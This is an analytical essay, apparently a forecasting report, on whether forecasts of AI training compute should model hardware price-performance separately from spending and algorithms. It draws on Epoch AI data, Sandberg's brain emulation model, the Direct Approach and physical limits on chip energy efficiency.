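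Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors also prefer to see the returns on each step before paying for the next, so longer lead times slow the growth of spending. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2× a year in 2025, which would have produced a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for lead times moves that date to about 2035. The slowdown has not appeared yet. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3× a year.

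### Ceilings

A budget can only grow until nobody is willing or able to pay more. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, estimates that one of the largest training systems will cost $22–28 billion in 2026 and that this cost will grow 2.35× a year, reaching $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. It describes the 2028 figure as borderline plausible and the 2030 figure as unlikely unless AI has become far more capable by then. The limit can rise, because an AI system that earns a trillion dollars a year would justify a budget that looks absurd today.

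Part of the growth in spending comes from longer training runs, and this part has an earlier limit. Training runs have been getting about 1.4× longer each year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. It expects the longest runs to reach that length around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, physical compute would grow about 3.7× a year instead of 5.2×, and hardware's share of that growth would rise from 24% to 30%. Developers could, however, compensate by buying chips faster.

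The limits on hardware, algorithms and budgets are unrelated, so there is no reason to expect all three to level off together. Hardware eventually meets physical limits, such as the size of atoms. Nobody knows the limit for algorithms, but the human brain suggests a minimum for how much they can still improve. Erdil (2025) estimates in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30, so some learning method reaches human ability with about that much computation. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 500 times as much, and still fell short of people at many tasks. If the brain estimate is roughly right, algorithms can improve by at least another factor of 500, which is nearly six years of progress at 3× a year.

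### When spending stops growing

At 5.2× a year, physical compute grows about 3,800× in five years. (The 3,900× given earlier comes from the unrounded rates.) If annual spending stays flat after year three but chips still improve by 1.49× a year, compute grows by 5.2³ × 1.49², or about 310×, over the same five years.

| What happens after year three | Growth per year in years four and five | Total growth over five years |
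|---|---|---|
| Spending and hardware both keep growing | 5.2× | 3,800× |
| Spending stops, hardware continues | 1.49× | 310× |
| Hardware stops, spending continues | 3.5× | 1,700× |
| Both stop | 1× | 140× |

A single growth rate can't represent these differences. Lowering the rate to 3.15× a year gives the correct figure of about 310× after five years, but it gives only 31× after three years, when the correct figure is 140×. A forecaster could instead change the rate at year three, but would then need to know the new rate. If spending has stopped growing, the new rate is the rate of hardware progress, so the forecaster still needs a hardware variable.

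*Slowdown After 2028* makes the same calculation for a longer period. It estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems will grow about 2,000× between 2022 and 2028. If budgets then stop rising and computing per dollar improves 1.4× a year, another 2,000× increase would take until about 2050. The date depends heavily on the hardware rate. The increase would take 19 years at 1.49× a year, 25 years at 1.36×, and 15 years at 1.66×, where the last two rates are the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval.

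A commenter objected that the post holds chipmakers' profit margins fixed. If customers stopped increasing their budgets, margins would probably collapse, and computing per dollar would rise faster for a while. The post's author replied that chip margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a training system, so removing them would save only 2.8 of the roughly 22 years. The reply seems right about the size of the effect, but the commenter was right that spending and computing per dollar interact.

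The same commenter preferred to split compute differently, into chip performance per unit of area, the area of chips produced, the share of them used in one training run, and the length of the run. Guesses for how these factors would behave in a slowdown imply that compute would still grow 1.56× a year. Over 22 years, growth of 1.56× a year rather than 1.4× yields more than ten times as much compute. A forecaster who separates hardware from spending still has to decide where to draw the line between them.

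### Separate beliefs and The Uncertain Future

Between 2024 and 2025, growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold slowed, while performance per dollar improved faster. A forecaster who uses a single growth rate for compute would lower it because of the slowdown, while one who uses separate rates would lower the rate for spending and raise the rate for hardware. The two forecasts would then differ most if budgets stopped growing.

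The Uncertain Future was an early tool built on this idea. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the web application mainly in the summer of 2008 and released it in December 2009. As Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) describe in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, it asked users for separate probability distributions on how long Moore's law would continue, how much computation it would take to model the brain, and the chance of a nuclear war or another major disruption. The program combined the answers into a distribution over dates for human-level AI. Users could read experts' estimates next to each question and defer to them on subjects they knew little about.

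A simplified example shows why the first two questions need separate answers. Suppose computing per dollar doubles every two years until Moore's law ends. A user gives equal odds to Moore's law lasting 15 or 30 more years, and equal odds to an affordable brain model requiring 100 or 10,000 times today's computing per dollar. The 100-fold gain takes about 13 years, so it happens in either case. The 10,000-fold gain takes about 27 years, so it happens only if Moore's law lasts for 30. If the two beliefs are independent, the brain model becomes affordable in three of four equally likely combinations, a probability of 75%. A second user who gets 40% can compare answers with the first to see whether they disagree about how long Moore's law will last or how much computing a brain model needs.

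Rayhawk and colleagues found that many users' favourite scenario turned out to have less than half of their total probability. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends estimating the date both as a whole and piece by piece. If the two answers differ widely, at least one must be wrong. It might be the piecemeal one, because an overall impression can draw on information that none of the pieces captures.

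According to the same page, the program wrongly treated all of a user's uncertainties as independent. Someone who is too optimistic about technology in general will probably err in the same direction on several answers, so the program would give too little probability to very early and very late dates. Separate variables don't require this assumption, because a modeller can link them, whereas a forecaster who uses a single trend has already assumed that spending and hardware change together.

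### Policies that act on one input

US export controls restrict which AI chips companies can sell to China, and Nvidia made a weaker chip, the H20, for that market. In early 2024, the H20 delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100, according to Epoch AI's data. If performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, H20 buyers were about 2.6 years behind. Quarterly spending on the H20 still rose from $1.75 billion to $4.4 billion over the following year, so in this case spending grew even though the policy had reduced how much computing each dollar bought.

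A total ban would work differently, because buyers would still have their money but could spend it only on other chips. The H20 also shows a weakness of using one hardware variable for the whole world. Without the H20, average performance per dollar in the second quarter of 2024 would have been 1.05 on Epoch AI's scale instead of 0.98. The average therefore understated what American developers could buy per dollar and greatly overstated what Chinese buyers of the H20 got.

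Some policy questions don't depend on how fast spending grows at the leading companies. Suppose a government wants to know who will be able to afford, in three years, a training run of today's standard. Computing per dollar grows 1.49× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, so the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls about 4.5× a year. A run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $1.1 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to keep expanding the amount of compute they monitor, or monitor a great deal from the start. The government can't get this estimate from a forecast of total training compute, since most of the growth in that total comes from the richest developers spending more.

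### More parameters and false precision

Every variable needs a growth rate, a range and perhaps a ceiling, and a model with many invented numbers can look more scientific than a guess. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, deliberately built a simpler model for this kind of forecast, but *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) still calls the assumptions behind its parameters "basically educated guesses". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has many more parameters and also bases only some of them on data. Changes to AI Futures Project's modelling moved its median date for the full automation of coding by three to five years, more than the new evidence did.

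A merged growth rate can also give false precision. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is 4× to 6× a year, which compounds to about 1,000× to 7,800× over five years. The 310× from the spending-stop example is far below this range, even though budgets could plausibly stop growing within that time. The interval describes how well the past trend fits and leaves out the chance that one of the trend's causes will change.

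The objection to a separate hardware variable is strong for forecasts of one or two years. Budgets for that period are largely committed, the merged rate and the separate rates give nearly the same forecast, and the extra parameters mostly add chances for error. From about three years onward, the merged rate's simplicity no longer makes up for the information it hides. Precision becomes a problem again for forecasts of several decades, since no data can support a growth rate to two decimal places for chips in 2045, but a modeller can keep the variable and give it a very wide distribution.

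### Extrapolating capability directly

A forecaster can also ignore inputs and extend a trend in what AI systems can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, while models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. Extended to mid-November, the line gives a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had scored 174. That is at the top of the interval, but it is a good forecast for a method that needs no data on chips, budgets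 or algorithms.

A more systematic test also supports the method. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores, some from a model's release date and others from its training compute. The error was 0.082 with release date and 0.105 with training compute. One reason is that release date reflects everything that improves over time, including algorithms, while training compute reflects only part of it. The result is therefore evidence against forecasting from physical compute alone, but none of the six methods used effective compute, which would have been a fairer comparison.

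Direct extrapolation fails when the trend changes. The line for models without reasoning, extended to November 2026, gives a score of about 146. That is 28 points too low, a gap equal to two years of progress at the newer rate. A hardware variable would not have prevented this mistake, because the change came from new training methods and from letting models compute for longer before answering.

Extrapolators also disagree about which curve to extend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried eight types of curve on four measures of capability. Three of the measures had sped up, and a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across those three. But several curves that bend upward also did well on each individual measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. One of the eight types reaches infinity on a definite date. Curves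 that give almost the same prediction six months ahead, the main distance in the test, can give completely different predictions for 2035.

The units are another difficulty. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. The size of an ECI point depends on modelling assumptions, so a straight line on the ECI could be a curve on another equally reasonable scale. Time horizons have more natural units, but forecasters have still underestimated them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, already reached about 12 hours.

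Erdil considers extrapolation the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems can already do to some degree, but advises against it beyond a few years. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table of important AI capabilities that omits programming, mathematics and answering questions, so extending its trends would not have predicted progress in those areas. Erdil prefers to start from the resources a task should require, and such a forecast needs an estimate of future compute.

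For forecasts of about a year, direct extrapolation is probably the better method, and a hardware variable adds little to it. Over two or three years, extrapolation remains a useful check. Beyond that, it can't show what would happen if budgets stopped growing, because it doesn't include budgets as a variable. AI Futures Project combines the two methods. It extrapolates time horizons to estimate how much effective compute a milestone will require, then models the inputs to estimate when developers will have it, on the grounds that compute and labour won't keep growing at the same rates forever.

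### Hardware's small share of recent growth

Hardware accounts for 15% of growth in effective compute in the worked example, and its share is similar or lower by other measures of progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examined how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. It attributes about 3× a year to algorithms, after removing hardware and the effect of competition on profit margins, and 1.3× to hardware. On a logarithmic scale, hardware's share of those two is 19%. Tadepalli cites total price declines of 9× to 900× a year, depending on the test and the score. If hardware contributed 1.3×, its share on the same scale was between 4% and 12%.

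This objection is largely correct for forecasts of up to about five years. Going from the low end to the high end of Epoch AI's interval for hardware growth changes the five-year total by a factor of 2.7, while whether spending stops after year three changes it by a factor of 12. Genewein and colleagues mention an estimate of 6× a year for algorithmic progress, which is twice the rate in the example and makes a difference of a factor of 32 over five years. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study algorithms and budgets first.

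However, hardware's share is small today mostly because budgets are growing quickly, and budgets are the input closest to its limit. When spending stops growing, hardware supplies all of the growth in physical compute and 27% of the growth in effective compute, assuming that algorithms continue to improve at 3× a year. The uncertainty about hardware growth also compounds, so over 20 years the same interval produces a 54-fold difference in computing per dollar.

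A larger role for hardware would not make up for the lost spending. In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to fully offset a slowdown in the growth of computing power. In the worked example, effective compute grows about 4.5× a year after spending stops, instead of 15.6×.

### Progress while chip value was flat

From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, hardware performance per dollar grew at only 6% a year, yet AI systems kept getting better. A forecaster might therefore reasonably question whether a separate hardware variable is useful.

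Compute kept growing mainly because spending rose. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sevenfold. The computing power of the chips sold rose by a factor of 7.6, and hardware progress contributed only 3% of that growth, measured in logarithms. Spending thus grew with little hardware progress, which is a reason to treat the two as separate variables. Spending can't substitute for hardware progress in this way for long, since few budgets can grow sevenfold every five quarters.

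AI progress in those months was also slower than people may remember. On the Epoch AI index, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, about 3 points a year. The dates don't support attributing this slow progress to flat price-performance and the later acceleration to Blackwell chips. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and Blackwell chips first appear in the sales data in the following quarter. Developers also need time to install new chips and train models on them, so any effect of better hardware on capability should come well after the sales.

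The objection is therefore strong for periods shorter than one generation of chips (about two years). A smooth growth rate of 1.49× a year would have been wrong in almost every quarter from 2023 to 2025, too high at first and then much too low. Over several generations, the flat stretches and jumps average out, and a smooth rate describes hardware progress reasonably well.

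## The shape of the hardware curve and its uncertainty

A modeller who gives hardware its own variable has to decide how that variable will change over time. A constant growth rate is the simplest choice, but it ignores possible error in the rate, physical limits, and unusually good or bad years. The four forms below all treat hardware progress as exogenous, meaning that it depends on time and chance but not on research or production.

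### Four formulas

Let H(t) be the computing that a dollar buys t years from now, divided by what it buys today. If it grows by a fraction g every year, then:

**H(t) = (1 + g)^t**

If hardware price-performance improves by 49% a year, a dollar buys 54 times as much computation after ten years. This fixed exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A Monte Carlo simulation that uses it has the same hardware curve in every run, so hardware will appear to contribute nothing to the uncertainty in the results.

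A modeller can instead draw the growth rate g at random at the start of each run and keep it for the whole run. Growth of 36% a year, the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval, gives 22× after ten years, while growth of 66%, the high end, gives 159×, about seven times as much. Within any single run, however, the growth rate never changes.

An S-curve adds a ceiling. The usual version applies to the logarithm of H:

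**log₁₀ H(t) = b + L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))**

L is the distance from the bottom of the curve to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, t₀, where it equals kL/4 orders of magnitude a year and half of the total gain remains. The constant k sets how sharply the curve bends, and b makes H equal 1 today. The table compares two possible ceilings with a curve that has none, assuming that today is the midpoint and that growth is now 1.49× a year.

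| Ceiling, relative to today | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54× | 2,900× |
| 1,000,000× | 48× | 1,300× |
| 1,000× | 36× | 290× |

The two ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000, but the curves differ by only a third after ten years. Ceilings are therefore hard to estimate from price data until the curve has clearly started to bend, because almost any ceiling fits the earlier data.

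The last form, a random walk with drift, makes progress uneven:

**y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)**

Here y is the natural logarithm of H, μ is the average yearly growth (the drift), and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, shocks are permanent. If a shortage leaves computing per dollar 20% below its expected level one year, growth resumes from that lower level, and the 20% is lost unless a later shock makes up for it. If the true process were a fixed line plus temporary noise, the next year's value would be back near the line. A memory shortage might well reverse itself, so the random walk probably overstates how long the effects of some events last. A long delay to a new generation of chips seems more likely to have a lasting effect.

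### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecast from a random walk should be. Suppose a forecaster estimates the growth rate from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The error has two parts. New shocks accumulate, which contributes K²τ to the expected squared error. The estimated rate is also slightly wrong, and that mistake repeats every year, which contributes K²τ²/m. Together:

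**expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

The error is in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.7 means being wrong by a factor of two. Future shocks and uncertainty about the rate contribute equally when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the record, m. Future shocks contribute more at shorter horizons, and uncertainty about the rate contributes more at longer ones. With three years of data, uncertainty about the rate becomes the larger part after only three years.

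The formula assumes that the forecaster knows K. Someone who estimates K from the same m changes faces more uncertainty. Measured in units of the estimated K², the expected squared error becomes:

**(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)**

This works only when m is greater than three. With three yearly changes, the expected squared error is infinite because a volatile technology can look steady by chance over so short a record.

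Farmer and Lafond tested the theory on old cost data. They collected series for 66 technologies, mostly chemicals but also transistors, memory chips, solar panels and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one they took a past year, estimated the rate from the preceding five yearly changes, and forecast the years that followed. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with actual costs.

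Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by autocorrelation, meaning that a good year tends to follow another good year. An autocorrelation parameter of 0.63 reproduces the errors well at nearly all horizons. But direct estimates from the individual series average only about 0.25, so the higher value may be compensating for something else the model leaves out, such as changes in the underlying rate.

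Forecasts also improved with longer records, up to the 16 years that the main test covered, which is a reason to keep older GPU data in a hardware forecast even though those chips are obsolete. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting, because Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by using each one's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The 13 technologies they dropped include nuclear power, whose cost rose.

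Forecasting from cumulative production instead of time does not remove these errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### What twelve quarters can show

To apply the formula to AI chips, a forecaster needs a value for K. Three years of data are too few to estimate it reliably, but related technologies offer a guide. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K is 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. Technologies that improve faster are generally more volatile. The table uses the transistor figure, the lowest of the three, and a central estimate of 54× after ten years.

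| What the forecaster knows | 90% range after 10 years |
|---|---|
| 3 years of data | 4× to 730× |
| 5 years of data | 6× to 470× |
| 16 years of data | 11× to 265× |
| The true average rate | 15× to 188× |
| Epoch AI's interval for the rate, with no shocks | 22× to 159× |

These ranges leave out autocorrelation. Including it at 0.63 would widen the three-year range to between 2× and 1,400×.

Other evidence about chips makes the 730× unlikely. The last two rows offer a more useful comparison. Even a forecaster who knew the true average rate would face a wider range than Epoch AI's interval implies, because chips could improve faster or slower than average over the decade. Like the interval for training compute, Epoch AI's interval for chips describes only a past trend.

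The interval probably understates the uncertainty about the past as well. Epoch AI computed it by refitting the trend to random resamples of the twelve quarterly averages. This method ordinarily treats the averages as independent, but neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips at the same prices. The growth rates before and after buyers switched to Blackwell chips, 6% and about 100% a year, both lie far outside the interval. A forecaster who extended the trend of the first six quarters would have predicted a gain of only 1.8× in ten years.

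In a random walk, the best estimate of the average rate uses only the first and last observations, because those in between cancel out. That favours 40% a year over 49%, which gives 29× after ten years instead of 54×. The older estimate of 33% a year gives 17×, which is below the low end of the interval. A modeller could reasonably centre the distribution between 33% and 49% and add yearly shocks.

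### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

The choice of formula can matter more than the choice of data. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) provides a clear example. It models the arrival of whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for scanning a human brain and running a working simulation of it on a computer. In the model, emulation arrives once there is affordable hardware, a way to scan a brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a simulation.

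In each run, the model draws the level of detail a brain simulation needs, from the electrical behaviour of neurons down to individual molecules, and converts it into a computing requirement. It also draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely. To project computing per dollar, it fits an S-curve to a random resample of historical data. Hardware is ready when the budget can buy the required computing power. The model also draws times for scanning and neuroscience. Serious work on scanning starts at some point within 30 years and typically takes about a decade, while the time for neuroscience varies much more widely.

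Sandberg ran 100,000 of these scenarios using data on computing that Koh and Magee published in 2006. One appendix repeats this with data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, and another replaces the S-curve with a plain exponential.

| Hardware curve | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs that never get enough computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
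| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

The dates cover only the runs that succeed, which makes the second row look more optimistic than it is. With the Nordhaus data, more than half of the runs never produce an emulation, so there is no date by which half of all runs have succeeded. With the Koh and Magee data, half of all runs have succeeded by some date between 2064 and 2080. The Nordhaus median is probably earlier partly because it leaves out so many difficult runs, in which the emulation needs a very detailed simulation and the hardware curve levels off early.

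The exponential gives the latest date, even though it has no ceiling, because it grows more slowly in the decades that matter. Growth in the historical data speeds up after 2000. An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and has to run through the whole record, so its slope is close to the long-term average. An S-curve can bend to follow the recent, faster growth and level off later.

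Suppose that computing per dollar grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year for 40 years and then by 0.25 a year for ten years, for an average of 0.13 a year. If an emulation needs five more orders of magnitude, a line at the average rate reaches that level in 38 years. A curve that continues at the recent rate reaches it in 20 years if its ceiling is high enough, and never reaches it if the ceiling is too low.

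Part of the gap between the S-curve's median of 2064 and the exponential's median of 2115 comes from which runs each median includes. The exponential eventually reaches any hardware requirement, so its median includes hard cases that fail under the S-curve and are left out of the S-curve median. Counting those failed runs would move the S-curve median to 2080 at the latest. At least 35 of the 51 years must therefore have another cause, and slower hardware growth is the obvious one. Sandberg reports that hardware is generally the last of the three technologies to arrive in the exponential version, while in the main version it is last in 56% of runs.

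### Hanson's objection to a cost floor

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the S-curve in an earlier version of the paper, which used the Nordhaus data and didn't report how many runs failed. In that version, the cost of computing approached a permanent floor by about 2040. Hanson accepted that physical quantities have limits and that costs might fall more slowly. But he thought it very implausible that they would soon stop falling forever, especially while artificial computing was still far more expensive than a biological brain, which evolution seems to have left far from optimal. He also pointed out that the model's budget never grows, as if the economy had stopped growing.

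The complaint about budgets is correct but makes a limited difference. A budget growing 2% a year would increase about 5.5-fold between 2014 and 2100, which is less than one order of magnitude. In the later version of the model, the 90% interval for computing per dollar in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude, so the extra funding would turn few of the failed runs into successes.

The objection to the floor is more serious, and Sandberg largely accepts it in the appendix on exponentials. He grants that a physical limit need not set a minimum price, since a rich enough civilisation might be able to afford vast resources. But the appendix doesn't show how the floor affects the forecast, because replacing the S-curve with an exponential both removes the ceiling and lowers the growth rate. A cleaner test would keep the recent growth rate and remove only the ceiling. Sandberg was wary of curves that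 change speed at a chosen date, because a modeller who can place the bend near or after the end of the data can get almost any result. Drawing a slower but positive future growth rate from a wide distribution would avoid both the permanent floor and a single arbitrary bend, though choosing the distribution would require judgement.

Many of the fitted ceilings are also too high. The median run with the Koh and Magee data reaches 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS per dollar in 2100, or 7.7 × 10^26 instructions per second for each dollar of hardware. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules of heat. Even if each instruction erased only one bit, one dollar of hardware would draw about 2.2 megawatts, and its electricity would cost over $200 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle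 get around this limit. The model leaves out the cost of energy, as Sandberg acknowledges, and derives its ceilings from the bend in old data, which contains very little information about physics.

### The Direct Approach model

A later model from Epoch AI takes its hardware ceiling from the size of transistors. The Direct Approach (2023) is a way of estimating how much training compute would be enough for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI combined that estimate with projections of spending, algorithms and hardware. The model builds its hardware curve in four steps:

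1. It starts from a projection of the speed of the best GPUs.
2. It adds a gain from specialisation, such as circuits designed for AI and shorter number formats. Each run draws a yearly rate from a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.1 orders of magnitude, or about 26% a year. The total gain cannot exceed 250×.
3. It sets the working life of a GPU at 1.2/(r + 0.1) years, where r is that year's growth in speed. At 30% growth, owners replace a GPU after three years. With no growth, they keep it for twelve.
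4. It multiplies speed by working life and divides by a price of $5,000 to get FLOP per dollar.

(Two of the published formulas contradict the model's description: one has a "max" where a cap needs a "min", and the other uses the ratio of two years' speeds where the text uses the growth rate.)

The projection in the first step comes from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu published in 2022. Using data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, they found that smaller transistors and more cores, the units that calculate in parallel, explained almost all progress in speed. Their model extends both trends until they hit limits. It draws the smallest possible transistor size from a distribution mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and 0.7 nanometres is not much larger than a silicon atom. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors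 in each, and the model draws a limit for that too. In the median run, growth therefore slows around 2030 and stops around 2033. The final speed is between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s.

These numbers refer to 32-bit arithmetic on a GPU's ordinary circuits. The H100 reaches about 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s on this measure, so the range is roughly 1.5 to 15 times its speed. Developers mostly use the much faster tensor cores, so the plateau applies to a measure that has become much less important for AI. The specialisation term has to account for the difference. Epoch AI based the projection only on size and left out chips with several layers of transistors and other types of computer.

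At its central values, the combined model projects that speed will grow by about 63% a year until GPUs reach their limits, then by 26% a year from specialisation until about 2046, and then not at all. Longer GPU lifetimes partly offset the slowdown. They rise from 1.6 years at 63% growth to twelve years at zero growth, so each GPU does about seven times as much work over its life. Owners probably would keep chips longer if new ones were no better, but the assumption of a fixed $5,000 price is harder to defend, given how much GPU prices have risen.

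Spending and algorithms also level off in the model, though gradually, through the function l × (1 − e^(−v/l)). The result is almost equal to the trend value v when v is far below the limit l, and approaches l as v grows. With all these limits, the forecast gives a 57% chance of enough compute for transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The last fifty years add only six percentage points because by then most runs have either succeeded or stopped growing.

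### Physical limits to chip efficiency

Energy gives another way to estimate a ceiling. If a chip needs a minimum energy for each operation, electricity eventually limits how much computing a dollar can buy, even if chips become very cheap.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the minimum energy per operation for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. In their estimate, an operation on 4-bit numbers has to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Each switch uses at least ten times the Landauer minimum, and perhaps several hundred times, because a transistor that held its state with less energy would make too many errors. The operation also has to charge the wires between transistors, which takes energy that depends on the length of the wires and the square of the voltage. Leakage, the current that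 flows through idle transistors, was small enough to ignore.

Ho and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation over the plausible range of each quantity. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. To compare this with existing chips, they assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12, so the limit is about 207 times higher. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

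Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a yearly efficiency improvement of roughly 40%. At that rate, chips would get from the H100's efficiency in 2023 to the central estimate of the limit around 2039. If the limit is one standard deviation lower or higher, the date moves to 2034 or 2044. Actual progress would probably slow before reaching the limit.

Some researchers think the limit is much closer. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that improvement is already flattening as chips approach a floor of about 100 femtojoules (1 femtojoule is 10^−15 joules) per operation. The H100 uses about 700 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, so that floor would leave room for only a sevenfold improvement. The paper cites Ho and colleagues as one of two sources for the figure, but their central estimate of the limit for a 16-bit operation is about 3.4 femtojoules. They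 estimate that 16-bit arithmetic currently uses about 150 femtojoules, excluding the energy needed to move data. The 100-femtojoule figure therefore looks more like a description of current chips than a limit.

A comparison of Nvidia's two latest generations gives the pessimists only weak support, because the figure for the older chip is probably too high. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the Blackwell B200 at about 4 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule and its successor, the Rubin R200, at only 2.5 × 10^13, since Rubin is faster but draws around 2 kilowatts instead of 1. The B200 figure implies 40 quadrillion operations per second, but Del Sozzo and colleagues give 14 quadrillion for the later B300. Doubling the B300's speed to allow for skipped zeros gives 28 quadrillion, still well short of 40. Sharma also notes that Rubin's gains come largely from faster memory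 and connections between chips, which peak operations per joule doesn't measure.

Transistor density shows clearer signs of a slowdown. *the pace of progress 4 years later* calls the recent lack of progress "stark" and reports that the 3-nanometre process the chipmaker TSMC introduced in 2023, together with a later revision, raised the density of the densest chips by only about 35%. It also argues that claimed physical limits often greatly understate how much further devices could shrink in theory. Ho and colleagues cite a 2005 paper that put the maximum energy efficiency for the technology of the time at around 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule, but El Capitan, a supercomputer from 2024, achieves 59 billion in Sharma's table. The 2005 limit may have been right for the technology of its time, but a forecaster would have been wrong to use it as a permanent ceiling.

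The estimate by Ho and colleagues is similarly restricted, since it excludes reversible computing, optical connections, carbon nanotubes, and designs that calculate inside the memory. Any of these could raise the ceiling if somebody made it work at scale.

An energy limit affects prices only when electricity is a large part of the total cost, which it isn't yet. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free and nothing else changed, the total cost would fall from $33,000 to $3,000, and a dollar would buy 11 times as much computing. If chips also became 207 times as energy-efficient, a dollar would buy about 2,300 times as much. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could multiply that by up to 16 for developers whose methods work at the lower precision. Cheaper electricity would increase it further. Cotra's hardware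 curve flattened after a millionfold improvement from 2020, which is more than CMOS chips could deliver on these assumptions, even with 4-bit numbers.

Average performance per dollar had already reached 2.3 times the H100's by the end of 2025, so roughly a factor of 1,000 remains at a constant number format, the lower of the two ceilings in the S-curve example. This ceiling reduces the expected ten-year gain from 54× to 36×, but yearly shocks could easily make a larger difference. Over twenty years, it reduces the expected gain from 2,900× to 290×. A ten-year forecast can therefore use an exponential with an uncertain rate and random shocks, while a twenty-year forecast also needs a ceiling, drawn from a distribution wide enough to include a successor to CMOS.

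## Whether hardware progress is independent of the other inputs

The formulas in the previous section make computing per dollar depend only on time and chance. In practice, AI spending helps to pay for chip research, and AI systems now do some of the design work. Concluding from this that hardware progress isn't independent enough to deserve its own variable would confuse three meanings of "independent".

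### Three meanings of "independent"

Hardware progress is a distinct explanatory variable if a forecasting model's formula has a separate term for it. It is an exogenous input if nothing else in the model can change it. It is statistically independent of spending if knowing how fast spending grows does not help a forecaster predict how fast computing per dollar grows.

A variable can be distinct without being exogenous or statistically independent. A shop's revenue, for example, is the price of its goods times the number it sells. Price and sales are separate variables, although a higher price usually means fewer sales, and an owner who tracked only revenue would not know which had caused a bad month. Similarly, physical compute is the product of spending and computing per dollar, even though the two can affect each other.

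Existing models differ in which of the three properties they have. The Uncertain Future, the web tool from 2009, had all three: a separate question about Moore's law, an answer that nothing else in the program could change, and statistically independent uncertainties. Tom Davidson's 2023 model has a separate term for computing per dollar, but that term is calculated from research within the model, and the model's random draws are correlated.

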